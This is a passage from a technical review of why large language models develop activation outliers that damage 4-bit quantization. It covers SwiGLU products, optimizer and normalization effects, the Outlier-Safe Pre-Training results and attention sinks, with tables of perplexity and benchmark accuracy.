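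Both are still present in recent models. In *OCGQuant*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the largest activations entering each layer were in the hundreds in two Llama 3 models and around 10,000 in two Qwen3 models, with medians near zero. The measurements don't show which tokens these values belong to, but the sizes are consistent with massive activations, since Raman and colleagues report a value of −300 on the first token in Llama-3.1-8B and −9,057 in Qwen2.5-7B. Massive activations in Gemma 3 can exceed 65,536 and overflow the 16-bit format float16, according to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025).

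In *OSC*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often outliers in Qwen3-8B stay in the same channel. They split the channels into groups of 16, 32 or 64. For each group, they selected the tokens whose largest value exceeded five times the layer's average magnitude and counted how often that value fell in the group's most common outlier channel.

| Input to | Share of outliers in the most common channel |
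|---|---|
| Query, key and value projections | 60–80% |
| Gate and up projections | 60–70% |
| Attention output projection | 40–50% |
| Down-projection | 20–35% |

If outliers occurred at random in groups of 32, the share would be close to 3%, so outliers are somewhat regular even in the down-projection. Zhang and colleagues report the same pattern in Llama3-8B.

The size of a model's largest activation poorly predicts how much quantization will harm the model. When Yao and colleagues rounded weights and activations to NVFP4, perplexity rose by 11% in Llama-3.1-8B but by only 4% in Qwen3-8B, which has far larger outliers. Finding the harmful activations requires keeping some layers in 16 bits while quantizing the rest to 4 bits.

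### Restoring one group of layers at a time

Liu ran this test on the 300-million-parameter model whose perplexity rose from 23.6 to 1,727 at W4A4. The model has 20 SwiGLU blocks and a 1,024-channel residual stream, and was trained on 5 billion tokens of educational web text. Rounding only its weights to 4 bits raised perplexity to 24.3, so nearly all the damage involves the activations.

Liu calls the layers that take the normalized residual stream as input "readers". These are the query, key and value projections (fused into one layer here) and the gate and up projections. The "generators" are the attention output projection and the down-projection, which take inputs computed within the block.

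| Layers left in 16 bits | Perplexity, everything else at W4A4 |
|---|---|
| None | 1,727 |
| Query-key-value | 323 |
| Gate and up | 141 |
| All readers | 31.3 |
| Attention output projection | 1,623 |
| Down-projection | 719 |
| Both generators | 694 |

Perplexities aren't additive, so this comparison uses losses in nats, the natural logarithm of perplexity. Full W4A4 raises the loss by 4.3 nats. Keeping the readers in 16 bits removes 4.0 nats of that increase, or about 94%, and leaves 0.28. Keeping only the generators in 16 bits removes 0.9. These reductions add up to more than 4.3 because the two groups' errors make each other worse, so the 94% includes some damage that depends on both groups.

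### Why the SwiGLU product has a heavy tail

The SwiGLU product is u ⊙ v, where u is silu(gate(x)) and v is up(x). Keeping the residual stream small limits both factors, but limits their product only loosely. If neither factor can exceed 20, the product can still reach 400. If the factors are independent, an entry where both are five times their average magnitude is 25 times the average magnitude of the product.

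Liu states the effect in terms of the fourth moment, the average fourth power, which determines kurtosis:

E[(uv)⁴] = E[u⁴] · E[v⁴] + Cov(u⁴, v⁴)

The covariance term is positive when the two factors tend to be large at the same time. Their product can have a heavy tail even if neither factor does. For example, a Gaussian has an excess kurtosis of zero, but the product of two independent Gaussian factors has an excess kurtosis of 6. If the factors are identical, the product is a square and its excess kurtosis is 12.

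Raman and colleagues recorded an extreme example in the second layer of Llama-3.2-3B. The largest values in the two factors, −36.5 and 13.67, fell on the same channel, so their product was −499. The next-largest product in the layer was −37. The down-projection turned that single −499 product into output values of 328 and −303, the massive activations that carry into later layers.

Other work also traces massive activations to the feed-forward layers. *House of Cards* (2024) found them in the intermediate state of an early feed-forward layer before they appeared in the residual stream. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that one fixed input channel triggers them. When that channel's value is extreme enough, the feed-forward output approaches a quadratic function that mixes a few columns of the down-projection matrix. Those columns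 have a few very large entries, so the output does too.

It is less clear whether the model needs the large product. When Raman and colleagues set the product to zero, the perplexity of Llama-3.2-3B rose only from 5.6 to 6.2. When they instead zeroed the massive activations in the down-projection's output, perplexity passed one million. These results are hard to reconcile, because zeroing the product also removes the massive activations it causes.

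The input to the attention output projection has less extreme outliers because it is a weighted average, which can't exceed the largest value it includes. In Liu's model, this input has a kurtosis of about 100, compared with 1,921 for the down-projection's input. The down-projection is also more sensitive to noise. Adding 10% random noise to its input raised the loss 2.7 times as much as adding it to the output projection's input. But the increase was only 0.005 nats, so the heavy tail of the down-projection's input probably matters more than its sensitivity.

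### Depth Registers

To see what a cleaner residual stream would achieve, Liu changed the training. Depth Registers set aside 64 of the 1,024 residual channels as "registers". RMSNorm then normalizes the 64 registers and the other 960 channels separately, each group with its own root-mean-square value and gains. A hinge penalty, which is zero below a threshold and grows linearly above it, discourages large values in the registers:

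penalty = 0.01 · average over tokens of max(0, largest register magnitude − 3)

The idea is to give the model a bounded place for large values that would otherwise appear in ordinary channels. Liu trained three versions on the same data with the same settings: an ordinary model, one with registers only, and one with registers and the penalty.

| Perplexity | Ordinary | Registers only | Registers and penalty |
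|---|---|---|---|
| No quantization | 23.6 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| W4A4, round-to-nearest | 1,727 | 671 | 119 |
| Same, readers in 16 bits | 31.3 | 31.3 | 31.0 |
| Same, generators in 16 bits | 694 | 249 | 62.4 |
| W4A4 with AWQ | 1,698 | 698 | 111 |
| W4A4 with SmoothQuant | 57.6 | 58.1 | 39.9 |
| W4A4 with QuaRot, separate rotations | 25.5 | 25.4 | 25.4 |
| W4A4 with QuaRot, full version | 26.0 | 26.1 | 26.0 |

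Registers and the penalty together cut W4A4 perplexity from 1,727 to 119 without making the unquantized model worse. The kurtosis of the query-key-value input fell from 35.9 to 2.85, close to a Gaussian's, while that of the down-projection's input barely changed, from 1,921 to 1,860. When the layers that read from the residual stream stay in 16 bits, quantization raises the loss of all three models by about 0.28 nats. These results are consistent with the product argument, in which the training change helps the inputs that come from the residual stream and has little effect on the rest.

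It doesn't fully repair those inputs, though. The readers are still the bigger problem in the treated model, where perplexity is 31.0 with the readers in 16 bits and 62.4 with the generators in 16 bits. The low kurtosis is misleading because Liu computes it within each channel, so a channel that is large for every token can score close to zero even though it coarsens the grid for every token. Kurtosis and damage also moved in opposite directions when Liu added registers without the penalty. Kurtosis at the query-key-value input rose from 35.9 to 44.3, while W4A4 perplexity fell from 1,727 to 671.

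Liu takes the rise in kurtosis as a sign that the effect comes from the penalty, not the partition into two groups of channels. The perplexities suggest that the partition helps too, but there is no model with the penalty alone to test this. It is also unclear how the penalty works, since it applies only to the registers before the first block, yet the inputs to readers throughout the network become easier to quantize. These results come from one training run per version, on a small model with little data. Liu presents Depth Registers as a way to study the problem and doesn't recommend them for deployment.

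The table's results for methods applied to finished models support that caution. SmoothQuant, which shrinks large activation channels by the same kind of rescaling as AWQ, works better on the treated model, with a perplexity of 39.9 instead of 57.6. QuaRot, which uses rotations, reaches about 25.5 on all three models, so rotation made the training change unnecessary in this experiment.

Liu attributes the remaining gap of about 2 points to the down-projection and argues that rotations can't suppress the outliers in the SwiGLU product, but the numbers don't establish this. Rounding every layer after a rotation adds less than 0.1 nats, well below the 0.28 nats that remain when the readers stay in 16 bits, so the rotation must help the generators. Rounding the weights accounts for about 0.03 nats of what is left. Liu didn't test a rotated model with its down-projection in 16 bits, which would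 show how much of the rest comes from that projection.

### The down-projection in larger models

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B, using MXFP4. Rounding weights and activations to 4 bits lowered average accuracy on four benchmarks by 6.1 points. Keeping the down-projections in 8 bits cut the loss to 3.6 points. On the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, the same change cut the loss from 2.5 points to 1.9. Part of the gain may come from the down-projection weights, which also seem to be in 8 bits. Even so, the down-projection appears to matter more here than in Liu's model. MXFP4's blocks of 32 values may explain the difference, because a channel that is always large damages only the other 31 values in its block.

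Further evidence comes from training in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. Fishman, Chmiel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling FP8 Training to Trillion-Token LLMs*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model on up to 2 trillion tokens. With ordinary FP8 training, the loss diverged after about 200 billion tokens. Training stayed stable when they left only the down-projection's input in 16 bits and kept the other linear layers in FP8, so they could rule out attention and normalization as the cause of the divergence.

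The failure came late in training because the weights had to align first. Each SwiGLU channel has two weight vectors, one in the gate and one in the up projection. In a channel that produced outliers, these vectors were almost uncorrelated at first, then became strongly correlated between 125 and 210 billion tokens as their norms grew. If both vectors equal w, the channel's output for a large positive w·x is about (w·x)², so doubling the input quadruples the output.

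Fishman and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the alignment. Suppose training with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) has converged, and the gate's input is usually far from zero. The two vectors then satisfy

w_up = A · w_gate and w_gate = A · w_up

for the same symmetric matrix A. Applying A twice returns each vector to itself, so the vectors must be equal or opposite. The proof overlooks one exception, in which A has both 1 and −1 as eigenvalues and the vectors can be a mixture of the two cases.

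Their remedy, Smooth-SwiGLU, rescales each channel of the product before rounding and reverses the scaling afterwards, so the function doesn't change. Training with it stayed stable and ran 34% faster than 16-bit training, compared with 27% faster when the down-projection's input stayed in 16 bits.

In FP8 training, Fishman and colleagues set each scale from earlier training steps, so a sudden spike could exceed the range of the format. A W4A4 model usually computes a new scale for each token, so a spike reduces precision instead. The FP8 result shows where extreme values form during long training, but not how much those values would reduce accuracy at 4 bits. It also suggests that results from Liu's model, which was trained on only 5 billion tokens, may understate the problem at the down-projection, because the weights in the FP8 experiment only began to align rapidly after about 125 billion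 tokens.

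## Do the optimizer and the normalization layers create outliers?

Both the optimizer and the normalization layers contribute. Channel outliers grow when the optimizer rescales each weight's update separately, as Adam does, and normalization can make them worse. Removing the learned normalization gains doesn't help if the model is still trained with Adam, and switching to the newer optimizer Muon helps only a little if the model keeps those gains. In the largest test, researchers changed the optimizer, the normalization and the embeddings together. Outliers didn't form over a trillion tokens of training, and the model kept much of its accuracy at W4A4.

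### The privileged-basis argument

The residual stream has no natural set of axes. Layers read from it and write to it through weight matrices, so one could rotate the stream by any orthogonal matrix R and build the same rotation into the matrices that read it:

(xR)(WR)ᵀ = xRRᵀWᵀ = xWᵀ

The rotated model computes the same function with different numbers in its channels. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) argue in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that no channel should therefore be special. A large feature should point in an arbitrary direction and add about 1/√d of its size to each of the d channels. With 4,096 channels, a feature of size 60 would add about 0.9 to each. If a few channels are large for nearly every token, something must favour the coordinate axes, and the stream is said to have a privileged basis.

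Kurtosis can be used to test whether the residual stream has a privileged basis. The coordinates of a random direction in a high-dimensional space look like Gaussian samples, so a stream without special axes should have a kurtosis of about 3 (an excess kurtosis of zero). A higher value is evidence of a privileged basis, although a value of 3 doesn't rule one out. Elhage and colleagues trained a 200-million-parameter model with 1,280 residual channels. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 channels reached magnitudes above 6, and kurtosis was far above 3. Randomly rotating the same activations reduced kurtosis to almost exactly 3.

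Two parts of ordinary training depend on the choice of axes. Normalization layers multiply each channel by its own gain, and Adam gives each weight its own step size.

### Normalization gains as amplifiers

Researchers first suspected the gains. In *Outlier Suppression*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied BERT, an early language model that uses LayerNorm, which is like RMSNorm but also subtracts the mean and adds a learned offset. They found the largest gains and the largest outputs in the same channels. They also rounded the outputs of twelve LayerNorms to 6 bits and measured their cosine similarity to the originals, where 100% means the same direction. The similarity was 93.3–98.6% with the gains included and 98.7–99.4% with the gains divided out.

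Their remedy, Gamma Migration, moves the gains into the next weight matrix. After the move, the rounded weights still had a cosine similarity of at least 99.9% to the originals.

This shows that gains amplify outliers in a trained model, but not how the outliers arose. In most current models, the gains can't enlarge the residual stream directly, because each block normalizes a copy of the stream, not the stream itself.

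Some current models also normalize queries and keys before comparing them, and a single gain there can still produce a huge value. *HiFA4* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced a large outlier in the keys of Qwen3-8B's first layer to channel 51, where the key projection's output is about 1.08. Normalization divides this output by the token's small root-mean-square value and multiplies it by a gain of about 34, giving about 155. These figures imply a root-mean-square value of about 0.24, so the division increases the output by a factor of about 4 and the gain by a further factor of about 34. The average gain for this channel across the model's 36 layers is only 2.87.

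Because the gain is a fixed parameter, it enlarges the same channel in every attention head, whatever the text. Dong and colleagues correct this by dividing the channel's keys by a constant and multiplying its queries by the same constant. The largest key value was 14 times the 99th percentile in the worst layer of Qwen3-8B, 8 times in Gemma 2 9B, and between 3.5 and 5 times in three other models. The enlarged channel affects 4-bit attention and 4-bit key-value caches, so a W4A4 test that quantizes only the linear layers won't detect the problem.

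### Why Adam depends on the axes

For each weight w, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient g and another, v, of the squared gradient. Xu (2026), in *Survey of Optimizers*, gives the update, which looks like this without weight decay and a correction for the early steps:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η · m / (√v + ε)

Here η is the learning rate, β₁ and β₂ set how quickly old gradients fade, and ε is a small constant. Dividing by √v makes steps relatively large for weights with small gradients. On the first step, the corrected ratio m/√v is the sign of the gradient, so every weight moves by about η.

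Suppose two weights have gradients of 3 and 1. Plain gradient descent moves them in the ratio 3:1, whereas Adam's first step moves both equally, in the direction (1, 1). In axes turned by 45 degrees, the same gradient becomes (1.41, 2.83), and Adam again steps in the direction (1, 1). In the original axes, that step is (1.41, 0), so Adam now moves only the first weight. Gradient descent takes the same step with either set of axes.

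Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, proves a general version of this. If an update rule applies one fixed nonlinear function to each entry of the gradient separately, its result must depend on the choice of axes. For Adam, the only changes of axes that make no difference are reorderings and sign flips. Singh also trained pairs of transformers that initially computed the same function but had query and key weights rotated relative to each other. The pairs stayed equivalent under gradient descent but diverged at the first step under Adam, and by the end of training with Adam the products of their query and key matrices differed by 56%.

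Singh's results show that Adam depends on the axes, but not that it places large values on them. The evidence that it does comes from training experiments.

### Rotating the axes during training

Elhage and colleagues first tested normalization by replacing LayerNorm with a version that has a single learned gain for all channels, so it treats every direction alike. The model performed just as well, but its activations had tails at least as heavy as before. Unequal gains were therefore not needed to produce the outliers.

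They then tested floating-point arithmetic, which could favour the axes because it loses precision when it adds numbers of very different sizes. Rotating the finished model barely changed its loss of about 3.02 nats. To check for an effect during training, they trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers:

- In the shared-rotation model, every layer applied the same rotation when it read from the stream and reversed it when it wrote back. The stream had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3, but the rotated vectors that entered the layers had tails as heavy as an ordinary model's.
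- In the independent-rotations model, every read and write used a different rotation. The stream again had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3, and the vectors entering the layers had only small tails, mostly in early layers.

Both models reached practically the same loss as an ordinary model. The outliers followed the axes of the layers' weights, which are the axes Adam uses, and became large only when all the layers shared those axes. Elhage and colleagues provisionally concluded, by elimination, that Adam was probably responsible.

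Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream*, trained a 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, whose updates don't depend on the choice of axes. Excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near zero with SGD.

SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so it isn't a practical substitute. The experiment also used a tiny model, and it doesn't show how Adam's rescaling produces large channels, which Caples and Neuhaus list as an open question.

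*S2D* (2026) concludes from this line of work that extreme magnitudes are mostly by-products of optimization. This is compatible with the finding that zeroing a trained model's outliers ruins it, because a model trained with outliers can come to depend on them even if another model could have learned the same task without them.

### Removing normalization

He et al. re-examined normalization by training several 130-million-parameter models with AdamW, the standard version of Adam with weight decay. Every type of normalization they tried led to outliers. The model whose normalization had no trainable gains reached the highest kurtosis.

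Removing normalization altogether did reduce outliers. Doing so without other changes makes training unstable, so He and colleagues designed the Outlier Protected block to replace the benefits of normalization. The block multiplies the attention and feed-forward outputs by a factor on the order of 1/√depth before adding them to the residual stream. It also limits the attention scores, usually by normalizing queries and keys, so that attention doesn't collapse onto single tokens. An optional third change rescales the input to the feed-forward nonlinearity.

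The new block didn't slow learning. Models with 1.2 billion parameters reached a perplexity of 13.9 on a collection of books with either the new block or the ordinary one. In a longer run on 90 billion tokens, the new model's loss closely matched the ordinary model's, and its kurtosis was at least ten times lower throughout. In 7-billion-parameter models trained on only 6 billion tokens, kurtosis averaged over layers exceeded 600 with ordinary blocks and stayed below 10 with the new ones. These kurtosis figures describe the residual stream, so they wouldn't reflect an outlier in the keys like the one in Qwen3-8B.

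It is less clear why normalization encourages outliers even without gains. He and colleagues offer a partial explanation based on how similar different tokens' vectors are. Take n tokens with d channels each, scaled so that the average squared activation is 1. Then

n²d · kurtosis + (sum of squared dot products between different channels) = (sum of squared dot products between all pairs of tokens, including each token with itself)

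If all token vectors have equal length, the right-hand side is nd² when the vectors are orthogonal and n²d² when they are identical. As tokens become more alike, either kurtosis or the correlations between channels must grow on the left. In a 1.2-billion-parameter model, the layer with the worst outliers had a kurtosis above 1,000 and an average similarity between tokens above 0.8, and the two peaked at about the same time. But the equation doesn't determine which term grows, and He and colleagues found that the link between similarity and outliers depends on the optimizer.

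Another explanation is that a normalized model has a use for outliers. One very large channel raises the root-mean-square value that divides all the channels, so it can shrink the others. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) describes this rescaling as essential for training and proposes GatedNorm, which gives the model a more direct way to do it:

y = RMSNorm(x)

output = sigmoid(gate(y)) ⊙ y

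The gate is a small learned network, and the sigmoid keeps each multiplier between 0 and 1. GatedNorm suppressed the persistent channel outliers in a model with 24.6 billion parameters, 1.7 billion of them active per token. If this account is right, removing the gains fails because the layer still divides by the root-mean-square value.

### Adam in rotated axes

He et al. also varied the optimizer. Lowering the peak learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0003 reduced outliers without slowing the small models' training. Raising Adam's ε, which weakens the rescaling of updates to weights with small gradients, also reduced them. But in the 7-billion-parameter model, raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ slowed training considerably.

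Their most informative test used SOAP, an optimizer that calculates a rotation from the gradients during training, takes an Adam step in the rotated axes and rotates the step back. SOAP greatly reduced outliers even with ordinary normalization. This agrees with the earlier rotation experiments, because SOAP keeps Adam's separate step sizes and changes only the axes.

He and colleagues then trained 125-million-parameter models on about 12 billion tokens and rounded their weights and activations to 8 bits. The models in this table used the same learning rate and no dropout.

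| Block | Optimizer | Kurtosis | Perplexity before rounding | Perplexity at W8A8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | AdamW | 61.4 | 15.40 | 59.0 |
| Ordinary | AdamW, larger ε | 43.6 | 15.19 | 216.2 |
| Ordinary | SOAP | 5.1 | 14.80 | 16.43 |
| Outlier Protected | AdamW | 12.0 | 14.96 | 15.60 |
| Outlier Protected | SOAP | 1.2 | 14.71 | 14.87 |

Either change prevents most of the damage, and the two together prevent nearly all of it. In the second row, the larger ε lowered kurtosis but the rounded model got worse, so kurtosis alone is not a reliable guide. The size of the increase is uncertain because that model's scores had a standard deviation of 87.5 when He and colleagues repeated the calibration.

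These tests stop at 8 bits, and both remedies have practical drawbacks. A model without normalization doesn't fit standard inference software. SOAP and its predecessor Shampoo are slow. When Park and colleagues compared training speeds on Google's TPU processors, Shampoo processed tokens at 75.5% of Adam's speed, and the SOAP program took at least three hours to compile.

### The three parts of Outlier-Safe Pre-Training

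Park and colleagues designed Outlier-Safe Pre-Training (OSP) to get the same benefit while training nearly as efficiently as with Adam and producing a model that runs in ordinary software. OSP combines three changes.

**The Muon optimizer.** Muon works on a whole weight matrix at once. It keeps a running average of the gradient, as Adam does, but no average of the squared gradient. Any matrix G can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold orthogonal directions and the diagonal matrix Σ holds the singular values, which give the strength of each direction. Muon replaces G with an approximation of

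UVᵀ

Muon keeps the gradient's directions but sets all their strengths to 1, so weak directions get as large a step as strong ones. If the gradient is rotated, the update rotates with it, so the coordinate axes have no special role in Muon.

Computing U and V exactly at every step would be slow, so Muon uses Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplications. In its simplest form, each round replaces X with 1.5X − 0.5XXᵀX, which changes every singular value σ to 1.5σ − 0.5σ³. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. Muon uses a different polynomial that brings the singular values close to 1 in fewer rounds.

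In Park and colleagues' setup, Muon ran at 97.9% of Adam's speed. It also needed a third less memory for weights and optimizer data, because it stores one running average per weight instead of two.

**Single-scale normalization.** OSP replaces RMSNorm with SSNorm, which has one learned number γ for the whole vector:

SSNorm(x) = γ · x / ‖x‖₂

The length ‖x‖₂ is √d times the root-mean-square value, so apart from the tiny constant ε, SSNorm is equivalent to RMSNorm with every channel constrained to the same gain, γ/√d. Park and colleagues also tried a fixed scale instead of a learned one, but one setting slowed early training and another made later training unstable.

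This is essentially the normalization that Elhage and colleagues found ineffective under Adam. Park and colleagues cite He and colleagues as evidence that normalization without gains prevents outliers, but He and colleagues saw this effect only with optimizers such as SOAP. With AdamW, it gave the highest kurtosis of the normalization types they compared.

**Embedding projection.** The embedding table holds a vector for each token in the vocabulary, and these vectors enter the residual stream first. OSP still trains the embeddings with Adam because Muon would slow training by another 6% and earlier work found that they converge better with Adam. But Adam can create outliers in the embeddings, which then pass into the rest of the model.

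To prevent this, OSP multiplies each embedding by a learned square matrix P, called EmbProj. Training starts with an orthogonal P, which keeps each vector's length but spreads a large value in one channel across many others. A second matrix sits before the unembedding, the final layer that turns the stream into scores for each token. After training, an engineer can replace the embedding table E with EP and merge the second matrix into the unembedding, which leaves the model with the structure of an ordinary Llama model.

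### The 100-billion-token ablation

Park and colleagues trained six versions of their 1.4-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. They tested each with plain rounding and with a Hadamard transform in the feed-forward part. The transform multiplies the down-projection's input by a Hadamard matrix H, which is orthogonal when suitably scaled, and does the same to its weights:

(hH)(WH)ᵀ = hWᵀ

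It spreads the outliers in the SwiGLU product over many channels before rounding, but it doesn't change the inputs from the residual stream. In both tables below, "Muon" means Muon with Adam for the embeddings unless stated otherwise, and the key-value cache stays in 16 bits. The first table gives average accuracy on ten benchmarks, in percent.

| Version | Excess kurtosis | 16 bits | W4A8 | W4A8, Hadamard | W4A4 | W4A4, Hadamard |
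|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 | 41.5 | 39.7 | 40.2 | 26.5 | 27.2 |
| Muon, embeddings included | 361.35 | 41.0 | 38.4 | 37.5 | 26.3 | 33.3 |
| Muon | 1,575.12 | 41.5 | 40.0 | 40.6 | 29.4 | 38.6 |
| Muon + SSNorm | 66.69 | 41.8 | 41.0 | 40.8 | 36.6 | 38.6 |
| Muon + EmbProj | 703.23 | 40.0 | 38.4 | 39.2 | 31.0 | 36.3 |
| Muon + both (OSP) | 0.04 | 41.4 | 40.6 | 40.5 | 37.9 | 39.1 |

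The second gives perplexity on WikiText-2.

| Version | 16 bits | W4A8 | W4A8, Hadamard | W4A4 | W4A4, Hadamard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 11.4 | 21.6 | 22.3 | about 100,000 | about 30,000 |
| Muon, embeddings included | 11.7 | 14.8 | 15.4 | about 1,000,000 | 24.5 |
| Muon | 11.4 | 13.8 | 12.9 | 934 | 15.7 |
| Muon + SSNorm | 11.2 | 12.4 | 12.2 | 43.3 | 33.7 |
| Muon + EmbProj | 12.3 | 14.8 | 13.9 | 99.7 | 22.1 |
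| Muon + both (OSP) | 11.2 | 12.2 | 12.1 | 19.4 | 13.4 |

Replacing Adam with Muon barely lowers kurtosis, and the model is still unusable at W4A4. Adding SSNorm makes the largest difference, raising W4A4 accuracy from 29.4% to 36.6%. EmbProj without SSNorm helps much less, and it lowers accuracy before quantization from 41.5% to 40.0%. With SSNorm, EmbProj adds 1.3 points of accuracy at W4A4 and cuts perplexity from 43.3 to 19.4. Only the combination of Muon, SSNorm and EmbProj keeps kurtosis near zero throughout training.

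OSP improves accuracy over Adam by 11.4 points at W4A4 but only 0.9 points at W4A8. It has a clearer effect on perplexity at W4A8, lowering it from 21.6 to 12.2, but switching to Muon alone achieves most of that reduction. An engineer who plans to keep activations in 8 bits therefore has much less reason to adopt the whole method.

The Hadamard transform hardly helps the Adam model, so rounding the inputs to layers other than the down-projection must be enough to ruin it. For the plain Muon model, the transform cuts W4A4 perplexity from 934 to 15.7 and raises accuracy from 29.4% to 38.6%, so most of that model's damage must involve the down-projection. When both use the transform, the full OSP model is only 0.5 points more accurate than plain Muon, even though its kurtosis is 0.04 and plain Muon's is 1,575.

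OSP doesn't eliminate the problem at the down-projection, either. W4A4 raises the OSP model's loss by 0.55 nats with plain rounding and by 0.18 with the transform, so about two thirds of the increase under plain rounding involves the down-projection's input. This fits the earlier finding that the SwiGLU product can have extreme values even when the residual stream doesn't.

Kurtosis is again an imperfect predictor of W4A4 performance. Training the embeddings with Muon as well, instead of Adam, gives much lower kurtosis but worse W4A4 results. With the Hadamard transform, Muon with SSNorm has a perplexity of 33.7, compared with 15.7 for plain Muon, although their accuracy is equal.

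The ablation also lacks a model trained with Adam, SSNorm and EmbProj, which would best isolate the effect of the optimizer. The tables therefore show how much SSNorm and EmbProj add to Muon, but not whether they work without it. The earlier single-gain experiment suggests that SSNorm would do little under Adam, but nobody in these studies tested SSNorm with an embedding projection under Adam.

### The trillion-token run

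Park and colleagues then trained an Adam model and an OSP model, both with 1.4 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. OSP took about 2% more training time. The table gives each model's accuracy, in percent, before and after rounding to W4A4.

| Benchmark | Adam, 16 bits | Adam, 4 bits | OSP, 16 bits | OSP, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (science questions) | 59.5 | 25.7 | 57.5 | 45.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 40.6 | 25.3 | 37.6 | 36.2 |
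| GSM8K (mathematics problems) | 14.5 | 0.0 | 10.5 | 0.5 |
| HellaSwag (choosing an ending) | 64.0 | 26.8 | 61.3 | 44.9 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 39.5 | 25.4 | 38.5 | 31.1 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 41.0 | 26.0 | 40.4 | 34.0 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 76.1 | 49.0 | 75.5 | 65.6 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 43.6 | 37.2 | 44.4 | 41.3 |
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 23.9 | 0.0 | 22.4 | 7.8 |
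| WinoGrande (ambiguous pronouns) | 56.6 | 49.9 | 55.8 | 49.8 |
| Average | 45.9 | 26.5 | 44.4 | 35.7 |

In 4 bits, OSP averages 35.7%, compared with a near-random 26.5% for Adam. It also beats the twelve open models that failed the same test, the best of which scored 29.3%. In 16 bits, OSP is 1.5 points behind Adam, and rounding to 4 bits lowers its average by 8.7 points.

OSP keeps nearly all its accuracy on CommonsenseQA but loses almost two thirds on TriviaQA and nearly all on GSM8K. TriviaQA and GSM8K require the model to produce an answer instead of choosing one from a list. On WinoGrande, which offers two choices, OSP's accuracy falls to chance.

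The widely quoted kurtosis figures, 0.04 for OSP and 1,818.56 for Adam, come from models trained on 100 billion tokens. Park and colleagues show that OSP's kurtosis stayed low throughout the longer run, even late in training, when outliers might have appeared.

With ten times more training, the OSP model still had low kurtosis but lost about twice as much accuracy when rounded to 4 bits. Its 16-bit accuracy rose from 41.4% to 44.4%, while its 4-bit accuracy fell from 37.5–37.9% to 35.7%. If Park and colleagues tested both models in the same way, something other than the outliers that kurtosis measures caused the larger loss.

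### Low-bit weights and remaining doubts

Park and colleagues also tested weight and activation precision separately on the models trained on 100 billion tokens with Adam, Muon and OSP. They lowered the weights from 8 bits to 3 and the activations from 8 to 4. The OSP model degraded least in both tests, and its perplexity rose smoothly even with 3-bit weights. OSP therefore helps with weight rounding as well as activation rounding. One likely reason is that large activations magnify the rounding errors in the weights they multiply.

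The main evidence for OSP comes from a single model size. Park and colleagues did not test it at 3 or 7 billion parameters, and they compared only Adam and Muon for their effect on quantization. They included Shampoo and SOAP only in the comparison of training efficiency, so one of those might work better than Muon with the other two changes.

The Adam baseline may also be unusually prone to outliers. He and colleagues found that higher learning rates produce larger outliers, and the baseline's rate of 0.005 was five times the rate they called aggressive. The learning rate can't fully explain the baseline's failure, because the twelve open models also fell to near-random accuracy at W4A4. But a baseline with a lower learning rate would give a fairer estimate of OSP's advantage.

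The OSP model still had attention sinks even though it had no massive activations. Applying rotations after training greatly narrowed its lead over the model trained with Adam.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that developers used Muon to pretrain the much larger models GLM-5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4. It describes the usual recipe as Muon for the hidden weight matrices and AdamW for the embeddings, output layer and scalar parameters. This recipe is closest to the plain Muon version in Park and colleagues' ablation, which had a kurtosis of 1,575 and failed at W4A4 without a Hadamard transform. The larger models may behave differently because their size, design and data differ, but using Muon is not enough reason to assume they are free of outliers.

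## Do attention sinks cause outliers, and does changing attention remove them?

Attention sinks make massive activations, outliers that occur on a few tokens, more likely, but a model can have strong sinks without massive activations. Giving each attention head a learned gate that can switch it off removes most sinks and shrinks most massive activations. It does less to reduce the channels that are large for nearly every token, which usually do more damage when activations are quantized to 4 bits. Only one study of gated attention in this report tested W4A4, and it had no ungated model for comparison.

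### What an attention sink is

An attention head turns its scores z into weights with the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

A head's attention weights always add up to 1, so they can't all be zero. When nothing in the text is relevant to the head, in most models the weight goes to the first token or to a delimiter such as a full stop. That token is called an attention sink.

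Sinks take up a large share of attention. In a 15-billion-parameter model trained by Qiu, Wang and colleagues (*Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, 2025), the first token received 46.7% of all attention on average, and 83% in one layer. Sink tokens tend to have small value vectors, so a head that attends almost entirely to a sink adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

### The do-nothing-head argument

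Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, argue that these idle heads cause outliers. In two late layers of BERT, they found that more than 97% of the outliers fell on separators, full stops and commas, always in the same few channels. The attention heads matching those channels put nearly all their weight on the same tokens. In an image model, patches of plain background played the same role. Their argument has four steps:

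1. A head that should leave a token unchanged puts its weight on an uninformative token whose value vector is close to zero.
2. Every other token's weight must then be close to zero. Softmax reaches exactly zero only if the gap between two scores is infinite, so the head needs a large gap.
3. Normalization shrinks large values before they reach the attention layer. To leave a large gap after normalization, the previous feed-forward part has to output something very large.
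4. No weight ever reaches zero, so training always has a gradient that widens the gap, and the outliers keep growing.

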